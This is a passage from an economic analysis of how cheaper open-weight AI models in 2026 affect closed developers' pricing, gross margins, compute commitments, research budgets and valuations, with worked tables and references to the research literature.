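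Token prices can also exaggerate an open model's discount. Kimi K3 cost $15 per million output tokens, half as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used many more tokens than most models to do the same work. Running the Intelligence Index cost $2,437 with Kimi K3, 29 percent less than with GPT-5.6 Sol ($3,443) and 57 percent less than with Claude Fable 5.

Alderson and Patience argue that open models can hold prices down even if customers don't switch to them. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that the threat to switch must be credible. A large customer can show Anthropic what the same work would cost on DeepSeek, get a discount and stay. Market shares alone therefore cannot show how much open-weight models affect prices.

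### What a price cut does to gross profit

Suppose the developer that can charge 10 sells 10 units. Its revenue is 100, its serving costs are 40 and its gross profit is 60. Then the lag shrinks from six months to three and the price drops to 7. The table shows how the result depends on the price elasticity of demand.

| | Price | Unit cost | Quantity | Revenue | Serving cost | Gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
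| Before the cut | 10 | 4 | 10 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Elasticity 0 | 7 | 4 | 10 | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| Elasticity 1 | 7 | 4 | 14.3 | 100 | 57 | 43 |
| Elasticity 2 | 7 | 4 | 20.4 | 143 | 82 | 61 |
| Elasticity 1, serving 30% cheaper | 7 | 2.8 | 14.3 | 100 | 40 | 60 |

Elasticity describes the response to a small price change, so the table treats the 30 percent cut as a long series of tiny ones. Quantity then grows by a factor of (10/7)ᵉ, where e is the elasticity. (The budget example near the beginning simply divided the two total percentage changes, which gives a higher elasticity for the same response.)

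With an elasticity of 1, customers spend as much as before, but the developer has to do 43 percent more work for the same revenue of 100, so its gross profit falls to about 43. With an elasticity of 2, gross profit rises slightly, to about 61, but the developer needs twice as much serving compute and may have to take some of it from research if computers are scarce. With an elasticity of zero, customers need a fixed amount and would leave without the price cut, so the cut keeps them but doesn't lead them to buy more.

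The elasticity that leaves gross profit unchanged depends on the gross margin. Let p be the price and c the unit cost. If the developer cuts its price by 1 percent, it loses 1 percent of p on each unit it already sells. It also sells e percent more units, each of which brings in p − c. The gain equals the loss when

e = p / (p − c) = 1 / gross margin.

At a gross margin of 60 percent, the break-even elasticity is about 1.7 for a small price cut and about 1.9 for a 30 percent cut, because the profit on each additional unit shrinks as the price falls.

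A developer with a high margin can cut prices more safely because it needs a smaller increase in usage to break even. Anthropic, whose gross margin was probably above 80 percent in the first half of 2026, would need a demand elasticity of at most about 1.25 to break even on a small cut. OpenAI, with a margin of 43 percent in 2025, would have needed 2.3. These figures assume that all revenue comes from customers paying by the token, which fits Anthropic better than OpenAI, whose subscribers pay a flat fee.

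In the last row of the table, the developer learns to serve each request with 30 percent less compute, so an elasticity of 1 is enough to keep gross profit at 60. A price cut that only passes on a saving in serving costs does not reduce the money available for research.

Ben Thompson's forecast that developers will make up for lower prices with higher volume thus holds only if customers respond strongly to lower prices or serving costs fall steeply. The best measurement shows a modest response. Demirer and colleagues used 32,539 daily observations to compare hosts of the same open model on the same day, and found that a price 1 percent lower went with about 1.1 percent more tokens. In the example, an elasticity of 1.1 would leave the developer with a gross profit of about 44.

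Even that figure is probably too high for the whole market in the short run. Customers who change hosts get an identical model, so switching is about as easy as it can be, and OpenRouter's software automatically sends many requests to cheaper hosts. Demirer and colleagues expect the market-wide elasticity to be substantially smaller. Over a year or more it could be much larger, because companies need time to build products that use cheaper models.

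*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, gives a far lower estimate of how much usage responds to price. Across models, a 10 percent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more usage. But people use expensive models because they are usually better, so this comparison doesn't reliably predict how usage would change if a developer cut one model's price and changed nothing else.

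### What customers paid and chose in 2025

In 2025, most customers chose closed models even though open ones were far cheaper. Demirer and colleagues compared the prices of 152 models and found that open models cost about 87 percent less than closed ones with the same Intelligence Index score, after accounting for differences in age, developer and some technical features.

Nagle and Yue found a similar gap on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. The usage-weighted average price was $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. The open models scored about 90 percent as high on GPQA but handled only 21 percent of tokens and brought in 4 percent of revenue.

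Many customers passed up an open model that was cheaper and scored better on tests. Alibaba's Qwen 235B outscored OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in science and coding at about a tenth of the price, yet customers used GPT-4.1 far more. Among models with similar prices and scores, open ones were used 63 to 88 percent less. So s in the pricing formula was large in 2025. Nagle and Yue suggest that switching costs, trust in familiar brands and distrust of foreign models may explain this, but their data cannot separate these reasons.

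They also estimated that if every customer in this position switched to the better open model, average prices would fall by about 70 percent and customers worldwide would save around $24.8 billion a year. The total is uncertain because OpenRouter handled only about 1 percent of the market, and its users probably switch models more readily than most, since they signed up for a service that makes switching easy. Closed models may therefore have been even more dominant elsewhere.

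Part of the price gap between open and closed models may exist because closed models cost more to run. Outsiders cannot tell how much more, because developers seldom publish the sizes of closed models. Nagle and Yue attribute the gap mainly to competition between hosts. They think cheap open models probably also hold down closed-model prices, but they cannot rule out other explanations. Closed-model prices hardly moved during the months they studied.

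According to Demirer and colleagues, the lowest price for a model as capable as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years. Yet the average price that OpenRouter customers paid per token stayed roughly level throughout 2025, because they kept moving to newer and better models that sold for about as much as the old ones had.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) also finds that prices of the cheapest models halved every 1.1 years and those of mid-range models every 1.55 years, while prices of the most advanced models showed no clear decline. The pricing formula would predict this pattern, because a developer can charge extra for being ahead of open models with its newest model, but not with an old one they have caught up with.

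Du also finds that prices began falling faster in May 2024 and credits competition for the change, but this doesn't show how much of the competition came from open models. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* attributes much of the faster decline to them, noting that DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o at roughly a twentieth of the price.

### The move to open models in 2026

Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI processed 62 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in one week of January 2026, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. In a week of July, their share was 23 percent. Use of these models nearly tripled over that half-year, but OpenRouter's total grew almost eightfold. The other 77 percent of July's tokens went to open-weight models and some closed models from other companies. Tunguz put the open-weight share at 69 percent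 in a June snapshot that counted all identifiable open and closed models.

Token counts exaggerate how much the shift to open-weight models hurt closed developers, because a million cheap tokens bring in very little money. Vercel, a web hosting company, runs a service similar to OpenRouter and reports both tokens and spending. Open-weight models rose from 11 percent of its tokens in April to 29 percent in June but still received less than 4 percent of spending, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026).

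Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that open-weight models reached 36 percent of Vercel's tokens and 8.6 percent of spending in July. All of the increase in spending went to Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, which cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models and were good enough for work that customers had previously given to closed models. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that open-weight models had reached 62 percent of Vercel's tokens by August 22.

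Among the closed developers on Vercel, Anthropic depends most on selling expensive models, yet it lost the least in July. Google's share of tokens fell from 24 to 11 percent that month, and most of the share it lost went to DeepSeek's cheap models. Because total volume grew by 59 percent, the number of tokens Google processed fell by roughly 30 percent. Anthropic's tokens grew by about half, and it received 65 percent of all spending. Its average price per token was 4.4 times that of all other developers combined, up from 3.4 times in June.

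Spending on everything other than open-weight models still grew by about 30 percent in July, though it might have grown faster without competition from them. Vercel calculates spending from list prices, so its figures would miss any private discounts that customers won by threatening to leave.

The average price per token on Vercel fell by 13.6 percent in the same month because customers sent more of their work to cheap models. With June's mix of models, the average would have stayed almost flat, so the 59 percent rise in volume does not by itself show that demand is very elastic. A shift to cheap models can reduce a closed developer's income even if the developer never changes its prices.

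The startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American startups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customize. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. These examples don't show how much less the companies spend on closed models.

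Many customers were looking for savings before Kimi K3 came out. In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* described companies' alarm at their AI bills. In a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, 40 percent reported that AI had saved them less than 10 percent of their costs. An AI consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Companies worried about their bills may use less AI, choose a smaller closed model or try an open one, and only the last of these is competition from open-weight models.

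### Price cuts by closed competitors

A customer compares a closed model with every alternative, including other closed models. Suppose an open model with a six-month lag would let a developer charge at most 10, as in the example, but an equally good closed competitor charges 8. The developer then has to charge 8, and the open model makes no difference to this customer. If the open model's lag shrinks to three months, the developer can charge at most 7, so the price falls by only 1. Without the closed competitor, it would have fallen by 3, from 10 to 7.

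Closed developers competed hard on price in the second half of 2026. In August, OpenAI cut the prices of two of its top models by up to 80 percent. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic dropped a planned price increase for Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-range model, according to The Stack's *Anthropic follows OpenAI with frontier model price cuts*. The price was due to rise in September from $2 to $3 per million input tokens and from $10 to $15 per million output tokens. Anthropic did not explain its decision.

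When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, its most capable generally available model, on September 1, it kept the base price at $10 for input and $50 for output but reduced some other usage charges, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported. Pressure on prices was again greater for mid-range models than for those at the top of the range.

Closed models soon put pressure on prices at the top of the range too. *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, describes three releases. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which tied with Fable 5.1 on the Intelligence Index at 40 percent of the cost per task. Nineteen days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which matched Fable 5.1 on most tasks at 40 percent of its API price. On October 13, Google launched Gemini 4 Argon at a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's price.

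Customers responded within weeks. About two weeks after its release, GPT-6 Astra accounted for 23.9 percent of estimated spending on OpenRouter. Opus 5.5 reached 33.4 percent in its fourth week. OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had only 5.9 percent about two weeks after its November release.

These shifts suggest that for many customers who want the best models, the main alternative to one closed developer is another. Still, OpenAI made its August price cuts a few weeks after the release of Kimi K3, and it may have been trying to stop customers from leaving for open models. If so, open-weight competition partly caused the cut that Anthropic then had to match.

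### How much of Anthropic's lost revenue to attribute to open models

Anthropic lost about $600 million of revenue to lower prices between the second and third quarters of 2026. This is the only published figure for how much lower prices have cost a frontier developer. According to the filing that Nolan quotes, the loss came from "price reductions introduced as part of new model versions and contractual discounts". It equals about 3.5 percent of third-quarter revenue. With the same usage and no such loss, revenue would have grown by about $6.0 billion instead of $5.4 billion, and Anthropic would have roughly broken even instead of reporting an operating loss.

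The net loss was probably smaller than $600 million, though, because lower prices led some customers to use more. A new model version may also cost less to serve than the one it replaces, in which case part of the price cut came from savings rather than profit. Contractual discounts need not be a response to competition either, since a contract can lower a customer's rate automatically once its usage passes a certain volume.

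The $600 million also probably leaves out some of the harm from competition, because it counts only price reductions. It would miss a price increase that Anthropic planned and then dropped, as it did with Sonnet 5. It would also miss the revenue lost when a customer like Lindy left altogether, or when a new company chose an open model from the start. The actual effect of open-weight models could therefore be larger or smaller than $600 million.

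Nolan suggests that competitors' price cuts may explain the reductions. Google's cheap Gemini 4 Argon came too late to have contributed, but OpenAI's August cuts fall in the right quarter. Kimi K3 was released in the same quarter, within a few weeks of OpenAI's cuts, so comparing dates cannot show which caused the reductions.

A better method would compare customers who can use open models with customers who cannot, for example because their security rules forbid Chinese models. Both groups can switch to OpenAI or Google. Suppose Anthropic's average price fell by 20 percent for the first group and 12 percent for the second. If the groups were otherwise alike, the difference of 8 percentage points would be the effect of open-weight competition. This method would still miss any price cuts that Anthropic or its competitors gave to all customers in response to open models.

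House committee chairs have proposed barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work. If Congress did this, contractors would lose an option that other companies kept, and the prices the two groups pay could be compared. If AI sellers then gave larger discounts to the other companies than to contractors, that would be good evidence that open models hold prices down.

Sales records would also help. Anthropic's sales staff presumably know which competing offer a customer mentioned when asking for a discount, so the company could add up the discounts by competitor. But a customer may mention the cheapest offer without seriously considering it. Customers' actual choices when a model is unavailable are harder to fake. Export controls took Claude Fable 5 off the market for three weeks before July 1, 2026, and records of where its users sent their requests during that time would show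 which models they considered next best.

Anthropic would also have to compare its price cuts with the change in each model's serving cost. If a new version costs 30 percent less to run and sells for 30 percent less, its gross margin stays the same, whoever prompted the cut. The margin falls only if the price drops by a larger percentage than the cost.

Even if open-weight models caused the whole $600 million loss, it was only about 6 percent of Anthropic's computing bill for the quarter. A repeat of the earlier example, in which the open-weight lag halves and the price falls by 30 percent, would cost Anthropic about $5.1 billion in a single quarter. This figure is based on third-quarter sales, with no increase in usage and no fall in serving costs.

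## How developers adjust research spending when profits shrink

A fall in profit leaves a developer with less of its own money for research, and it can also raise or lower the return on that research. In *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, Griffith and Van Reenen (2021) write that the economist Joseph Schumpeter described both effects in the 1940s. He thought competition reduced what a successful innovator could earn and left companies with less to invest beforehand. Griffith and Van Reenen note that the shortage of money matters only if outside finance works imperfectly, because otherwise a company with a profitable idea could borrow or sell a stake to investors.

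### Why research is hard to finance from outside

Suppose a research project costs 100 and should bring in 115 a year later. A company with spare cash that would otherwise earn 5 percent in the bank gains by paying for the project. A company without cash has to ask investors, and if they want a return of 20 percent, it will drop the same project. A fall in profit can therefore stop research that is still worth doing.

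Hall and Lerner (2009), in *The Financing of R&D and Innovation*, review why outside investors charge more to fund research and development (R&D) than to fund other investments. One reason is that the results are extremely uncertain. A few huge successes can account for so much of the total profit from innovation that the usual ways of pricing risk stop working. A project with a small chance of great success may be worth continuing even if its expected return looks too low, because the company can learn more and stop later.

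Insiders also know more than investors about a project's chances. If half of all projects are worth 150 and half are worth 50, investors who can't tell them apart will pay at most 100 for any of them. Owners of the good projects then won't sell, so only bad ones remain on offer, and investors who realize this will pay only 50. Telling investors more would help, but competitors could use the same information to copy the idea. A frontier developer has this problem with its unreleased models.

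Another reason lenders stay away is that research leaves little to seize if the company fails. Much of the knowledge is in employees' heads and is worth less to anyone else. Interest payments also take cash from research programs that need steady funding.

The lack of collateral is less of a problem for research compute than for most research, because other companies can use the same chips and data centers. Suppliers and lenders can therefore finance them without judging the research itself. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports potential financing of $42 billion from the chip company Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Getting computers on credit may thus be easier for a frontier developer than borrowing to pay scientists is for an ordinary research company.

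Hall and Lerner conclude that small and new companies pay more for outside money, even when venture capital is available. The evidence for large companies is mixed, although they too seem to prefer paying for research with their own funds.

### Evidence from the 1990s technology boom

Good prospects often raise both a company's profits and its research spending. Hall and Lerner write that the ideal test would be to give companies extra cash for reasons unrelated to their prospects and see whether they spent it on research. The American stock market boom of the late 1990s is a rough substitute. Young technology companies could suddenly raise large sums by selling shares, and a few years later they no longer could.

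Brown, Fazzari and Petersen (2009), in *Financing Innovation and Growth*, studied American companies in seven high-tech industries, including drugs, computers and software, from 1990 to 2004. They counted a company as young for 15 years after its share price first appeared in a standard database, and as mature after that. Martinsson (2009), in *Equity Financing and Innovation*, a European version of the study, reports that the young American companies spent an average of 19.4 percent of their assets on R&D each year and the mature ones 9.8 percent.

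Both studies start from how a company would spread its research over time if money were always available at the same cost. In simplified form, the equation is

r′ = ar − br² + c(cash flow) + d(share sales) + other factors,

where r is this year's R&D as a share of assets and r′ is next year's. If companies can raise money freely, a and b should both be close to 1, and the money coming in should not help to predict research. If c and d are clearly positive, research probably depends on the company's own cash and on what investors provide.

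Brown and colleagues found that the supply of finance affected R&D spending at young companies, but they found no such effect at mature ones. The effect was large enough for changes in the supply of finance to explain most of the 1990s boom in American R&D.

*Public Entrants, Public Equity Finance and Creative Destruction in the High-Tech Sector* (Brown and Petersen, 2007) also covers the bust. R&D at companies that had gone public since 1970 rose and fell with their share sales, while R&D at older companies changed little. For the newer companies, share sales were the only source of finance with a clear and important effect on research. Investors' willingness to buy shares seems to have mattered more than the companies' own cash flow, which counts against the simplest version of the squeeze argument.

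However, companies that can raise money easily do not always do more research. Martinsson studied about 700 high-tech companies in ten European countries. In Britain, newly listed companies that sold more shares also did more research, much as in the United States. Newly listed companies in continental Europe also had a boom in share sales, but he found no such effect on their research. Their yearly share sales then fell from 70 percent of their assets at the peak to 9 percent in 2001.

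The American results may also partly reflect better research opportunities. Investors might have bought shares in young companies because the internet had made their projects more promising, in which case some of the extra research would have happened anyway. Comparing these companies with mature ones in the same industries makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, but young companies may have had more to gain from the internet.

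Anthropic and OpenAI would both count as young under the 15-year definition, while Google would count as mature and can pay for AI research from its other businesses. The 1990s evidence therefore suggests that a drop in AI profits would affect research at Anthropic and OpenAI more than at Google. But the leading new companies that Brown and Petersen studied raised only a little over $1 billion each on average by selling shares, while Anthropic had raised more than $140 billion by mid-2026.

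Savings can delay the effect of lower profits for a long time. Brown, Martinsson and Petersen (2010), in *Do Financing Constraints Matter for R&D?*, studied companies in 16 European countries and found that young ones often held two to three times their yearly R&D budget in cash. They found almost no connection between research spending and cash flow until they accounted for share sales and companies' use of savings, after which the connection was strong. Studies that ignore savings can therefore understate how much a loss of income threatens research.

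Tully reports that Anthropic has $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to cover its whole computing bill for about three years at the third quarter's rate. With that reserve, Anthropic might not change its research spending for several quarters after its profits fell, but this would not prove that profits don't matter.

Companies usually protect research budgets because at least half of the money pays scientists and engineers, who take their knowledge with them if they leave. This reason applies less to a frontier developer such as Anthropic, which spent more on compute in the third quarter of 2026 than on all other operating costs combined. A developer can cut compute without losing its researchers' knowledge, but this saves money only if its contracts allow it to stop paying.

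### How competition changes the reward for research

A company that already earns a lot from its current product has less to gain by replacing it. If a better product would earn 90, a monopolist that already earns 60 would gain only 30 from it, while a company that earns nothing today would gain the full 90. Economists call this the replacement effect, and it comes from an argument Kenneth Arrow made in 1962. If competition takes away the profits on today's AI model, building the next one can become more attractive.

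Griffith and Van Reenen also describe an opposing argument by Richard Gilbert and David Newbery. Suppose a monopolist earns 60, but would earn only 20 if a newcomer got a new technology first and they split the market. The monopolist would pay up to 40 to get the technology first, while the newcomer would pay only up to 20. This gives leading AI developers a reason to keep spending. But the argument assumes that the leader can shut out competitors by getting the technology first, and no AI developer can stop others from training similar models.

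*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) combines the positive and negative effects of competition in one theory. When two companies are level, stronger competition cuts their current profits more than it cuts the profits of whichever gets ahead, so both have more reason to innovate. A company that is far behind already earns little, so competition mainly reduces what it could earn by catching up, and it has less reason to try. As competition increases, fewer industries have level companies and more have a clear leader and followers. Innovation across the economy should therefore first rise and then fall.

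Their data fit this inverted U. They followed 311 British companies in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994 and counted patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. They measured competition as 1 minus the average profit margin, after operating costs and the cost of capital. On the estimated curve, patenting peaks at a margin of about 5 percent and is roughly a third lower at margins of 1 percent and 10 percent.

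Successful innovation can itself reduce competition, so Aghion and colleagues also looked at changes in competition that had outside causes, namely privatizations, the European single market and decisions by the competition authority. They again found an inverted U. They found the same shape when they used R&D spending instead of patents, but that sample was too small for a statistically significant result.

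The 5 percent peak can't be used to estimate the best margin for an AI developer, because OpenAI's adjusted operating margin was −109 percent in the third quarter of 2026, far outside the range the curve could describe. But a simple example shows how the same mechanism might work in AI.

Suppose two closed developers each have a model worth 20 to every customer, and there are no serving costs. The best open model is free and worth 12. If the developers avoid a price war, each can charge 8 and serve half the customers, earning an average of 4 per customer across the whole market. One of them then releases a model worth 30. The other cuts its price to zero to try to keep its customers, but the leader can still charge 10 and win the whole market. The leader's earnings rise from 4 to 10 per customer.

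| Value of the best open model | Earnings without the new model | Earnings with the new model | Gain from the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| 16 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| 20 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 25 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 28 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

As the open model improves from 12 to 20, the developers earn less from their current models but would gain more from a better one. Once the open model is better than both current closed models, further improvement also reduces the reward for getting ahead, as in jessicata's model, so developers have less money for research and less reason to do it.

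The example leaves out the cost of the new model and the chance that both developers release one. It also depends on how hard the closed developers already compete. If they are in a price war, they earn nothing from their current models in any row, so an open model worth less than 20 does not change the gain.

In late 2026, the best open models were several months behind the best closed ones, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were close enough for each new release to win customers quickly. Competition from open-weight models was therefore unlikely to weaken these companies' incentive to build better models, although it could still leave them with less money to do so. In the mid-range, where open models had largely caught up, the reward for a small improvement may already have been shrinking.

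Closed developers that have fallen behind have less reason to keep spending on research. Suppose a price war is under way, and a developer's model is worth 15 while its competitors' models are worth 20. The developer earns nothing now and would still earn nothing after catching up, so research pays only if it can overtake them. Open-weight models could therefore push weaker closed developers out of the race while the leaders keep going. A lagging company might still train models for its own services, since it can benefit from them without selling access.

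### What compute contracts commit developers to

Much of a developer's computing bill comes from contracts signed in advance, which limits how far the developer can cut the bill when its income falls. The argument so far has left out this limit. The $895.4 billion in such contracts that Anthropic reported in November 2026 covers about two decades, according to Rijo. Google's cloud business accounts for about $121.3 billion of that total, up from the $114.5 billion that Anthropic reported a week earlier.

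Tully examined seven of Anthropic's agreements, worth $630 billion. Of that, $441 billion (70 percent) was non-cancellable, so Anthropic must pay it whether or not it uses the computers. The share may differ for the full $895.4 billion.

Forlini reports that $417 billion of the contracts start in 2026 or 2027 and last between one and 20 years. Others, worth $125 billion to $150 billion, start between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic can also use up to $120.5 billion of compute from SpaceX through 2029, and it has begun leasing equipment for dedicated data centers, with $125.2 billion in rent over five years.

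Fixed contracts change how a developer responds to lower income. Suppose the developer in the budget example near the beginning of this reference has to pay its whole compute bill of 90, which covers both serving and research, whatever happens.

| | Revenue | Other costs | Compute bill | Used for serving | Used for research | Needed from investors or savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 30 | 90 | 40 | 50 | 20 |
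| A fifth of customers leave | 80 | 30 | 90 | 32 | 58 | 40 |
| Price falls by a fifth, same volume | 80 | 30 | 90 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| Price falls by a fifth, volume grows by half | 120 | 30 | 90 | 60 | 30 | 0 |

When customers leave, the developer can use the spare computers for research, since it has to pay for them anyway. Research compute rises from 50 to 58. But the developer now needs 40 a year from investors or savings, twice as much as before. If it has savings of 60 and cannot raise more, it will run out of money in a year and a half instead of three years.

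A price cut with no change in volume creates the same shortfall but frees no computers. In the last row, lower prices bring in so many new customers that the developer no longer needs outside money. But serving those customers takes capacity away from research, so research compute falls to 30 unless the developer can rent more. In the short run, then, research can slow down when a developer gains customers and speed up when it loses them.

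Moving computers between serving users and doing research takes some technical work. Anthropic has spent years on software that assigns tasks to different kinds of chips at different cloud companies, which should make such moves easier. Some research also uses computers much as serving does, for example when a model generates practice answers for its own training. But computers that serve users well may be less suitable for a very large training run, which needs many chips with fast connections between them.

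A developer could also rent spare capacity to others if its contracts allow it. Short-term compute was expensive in late 2026, so an old contract at a low price was valuable. If demand for AI weakened, compute prices would probably fall along with the developer's sales, leaving it with less rental income and less revenue to pay for its contracts.

Long compute contracts have some of the same risks as debt. Hall and Lerner cite a study of companies in economic distress, which found that research-intensive companies with heavy debts suffered more than others. Developers that expect lower profits may therefore avoid long contracts and pay more for short ones, which would get them less compute for the same money.

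Anthropic's contracts also make it unlikely that its compute will fall quickly. The $69.8 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026 is far more than its computing bill, which ran at about $40 billion a year in the third quarter. Even if profits fell sharply, Anthropic would probably have more compute in 2027 than in 2026, unless it renegotiated or defaulted. Lower profits would more likely affect the contracts it signs for later years.

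OpenAI plans to spend $856 billion on compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. The figure comes from a presentation that OpenAI prepared in July for a computing deal, and OpenAI has not necessarily signed contracts for all of the spending. In February, OpenAI had told investors to expect about $600 billion by 2030, though that target may have left out some infrastructure.

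The same presentation forecasts free cash flow of −$278 billion over the period, compared with about −$305 billion in a May projection. The expected cash loss shrank even though planned spending grew, because partners would finance much of the construction.

OpenAI's plan depends heavily on revenue growing from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. If revenue grew at a steady rate, it would total about $760 billion over the five years. If prices were 10 percent lower throughout, with the same usage and costs, revenue would fall by $76 billion and the cash loss would rise from $278 billion to $354 billion. OpenAI would then have to raise more money or cut some planned spending, and it could more easily cut spending that isn't yet under contract.

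### What companies cut first

*Research and/or Development?* (Mezzanotti and Simcoe, 2023) uses the 2008 financial crisis to study which kinds of research spending companies cut when money is scarce. It draws on confidential US Census data that separate research, which seeks new knowledge, from development, which turns existing knowledge into products. The paper compares companies by how much of their long-term debt came due in 2008 relative to their cash. Companies had taken on this debt before the crisis, so the amount due in 2008 had little to do with their research prospects that year.

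Refinancing needs one standard deviation higher were associated with an 8 percent fall in a company's American R&D. Almost all of the cut was to research rather than development, and about two-thirds of the savings came from labor costs. The companies did not just postpone the work to the following year, and they produced fewer citation-weighted patents over the next three to five years.

Companies spent less on development when other companies with similar technology came under financial pressure. Mezzanotti and Simcoe think companies protect development partly to keep up with competitors, although they cannot rule out every other explanation. If they are right, the effect of price pressure on AI development depends on whether it hits all frontier developers or only some. Anthropic would find it hard to delay its next model while Google kept releasing new ones. But if every developer were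 short of money, each could slow down with less risk of falling behind.

For a frontier developer, training and improving the next model for sale is closest to development, while experiments with new designs that may take years to pay off are closer to research. A developer short of money might therefore keep releasing models on schedule but cut the experiments behind later ones, in which case outsiders wouldn't notice the damage for a year or more. Because compute is such a large part of its costs, it would probably save more on computers and less on staff than the companies in 2008 did.

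By the same reasoning, shrinking profits would affect AI safety work unevenly. A developer needs some safety tests before it can release a model, so it has a commercial reason to keep them. Long-term research on controlling future models brings in little revenue in the near term and would be easier to cut. The published cost breakdowns for Anthropic and OpenAI do not list safety work separately, so such a cut might not be visible in their accounts.

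Anthropic and OpenAI both spent more in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, even though they had cut some prices. But both could still raise money, and Anthropic had ample savings, so this is weak evidence of what they would do if they ran short.

Both also have spending they could cut before they gave up their most valuable research. Anthropic's short-term compute, $5.0 billion in the third quarter, would be the easiest to cut because the company could let the rentals expire. That amount is almost as much as it would have lost that quarter if prices had been 30 percent lower. But with less compute, Anthropic would still have to choose between turning customers away and running fewer experiments.

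OpenAI could reduce its marketing. If its prices in 2025 had been a fifth lower with the same usage, it would have lost about $2.6 billion in revenue, a little less than half of the $5.7 billion it spent on sales and marketing. Cutting marketing by that amount would have protected the research budget for the year, though it might have lost OpenAI some customers later. OpenAI could also save compute by limiting what free users can do, but it would lose some who would have become subscribers, and others might switch to a free open-weight model.

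## Why investors fund developers before they are profitable

OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.9 billion in 2025, and a few months later investors put another $122 billion into it. People who buy shares in a company with such losses are paying for profits it may earn later. A frontier developer could earn those profits by building a large but ordinary business selling AI, or by building transformative AI and keeping a good part of the gains.

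### A simple valuation

Let A be what the transformative payoff would be worth to the company's shareholders today, and p the chance that this company captures it. Let C be the value of its ordinary business if it doesn't. The company is then worth

V = pA + (1 − p)C.

Suppose p is 5 percent, A is $20 trillion and C is $500 billion. V is then about $1.48 trillion, of which $1 trillion, or about two-thirds, comes from the chance of the payoff and $475 billion from the ordinary business. These inputs are invented, but the total is close to the $1.5 trillion valuation at which Anthropic hoped to go public, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*.

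The table shows how V responds to bad news, in billions of dollars.

| | p | A | C | V | Change in V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 20,000 | 500 | 1,475 | |
| Ordinary business loses half its value | 5% | 20,000 | 250 | 1,238 | −16% |
| Ordinary business loses half, and p falls | 3% | 20,000 | 250 | 843 | −43% |
| Only the payoff loses half its value | 5% | 10,000 | 500 | 975 | −34% |
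| All three fall | 3% | 10,000 | 250 | 543 | −63% |

The second row shows the expectations argument most clearly. If open-weight competition destroys half of the ordinary business, the company still keeps 84 percent of its value.

But weak sales can also lower p. A developer that earns less has less of its own money for research, and customers leaving for a competitor may be a sign that the competitor's models are better. In the example, each percentage point of p is worth $195 billion, so a drop of 1.2 points removes as much value as losing half of the ordinary business. Nobody can estimate p that precisely, so an investor's guess about how much weak sales lower it can matter more than the lost sales.

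Price pressure could also raise p for the strongest developers by driving weaker ones out of the market. If C fell by half, a rise in p from 5 to 6.2 percent would offset the loss.

Open-weight models may also lower A, because the payoff depends on how long the winner can charge for what it has built. Suppose transformative AI would earn the winner $2 trillion a year for ten years, or $20 trillion without discounting later earnings. If an open-weight model catches up after six months and competition then cuts the winner's profit by 90 percent, the winner earns $1 trillion in the first six months and $1.9 trillion over the remaining nine and a half years. A falls to $2.9 trillion. V falls to $620 billion, most of which comes from the ordinary business.

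This worry is reasonable because open models have been about three to six months behind the best closed ones. However, a developer with transformative AI might not release it. The developer could use it to speed up its own research and widen its lead, or to design drugs and sell those instead.

A company can still raise money at a lower valuation, but it has to give new investors a larger share for the same amount. A developer worth $1,475 billion can raise $60 billion by giving new investors 3.9 percent of the company. If it is worth $843 billion, it has to give them 6.6 percent.

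Whether the money should go into research is a separate decision. At $195 billion per percentage point, an extra $60 billion of research pays for itself if it raises p by 0.31 points. Halving C hardly changes this threshold. If A is only $2.9 trillion, though, a percentage point is worth $24 billion, and the same research would have to raise p by 2.5 points. So open-weight models weaken the motive for research far more if they convince investors that a winner couldn't keep its gains than if they only reduce today's profits. (The calculation leaves out that research also protects the ordinary business, since customers want recent models.)

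A also depends on when the payoff comes. If investors want a return of 15 percent a year, a payoff of about $81 trillion in ten years is worth $20 trillion today. A two-year delay would cut that to about $15 trillion.

It is tempting to run the formula backwards and work out p from a company's valuation:

p = (V − C) / (A − C).

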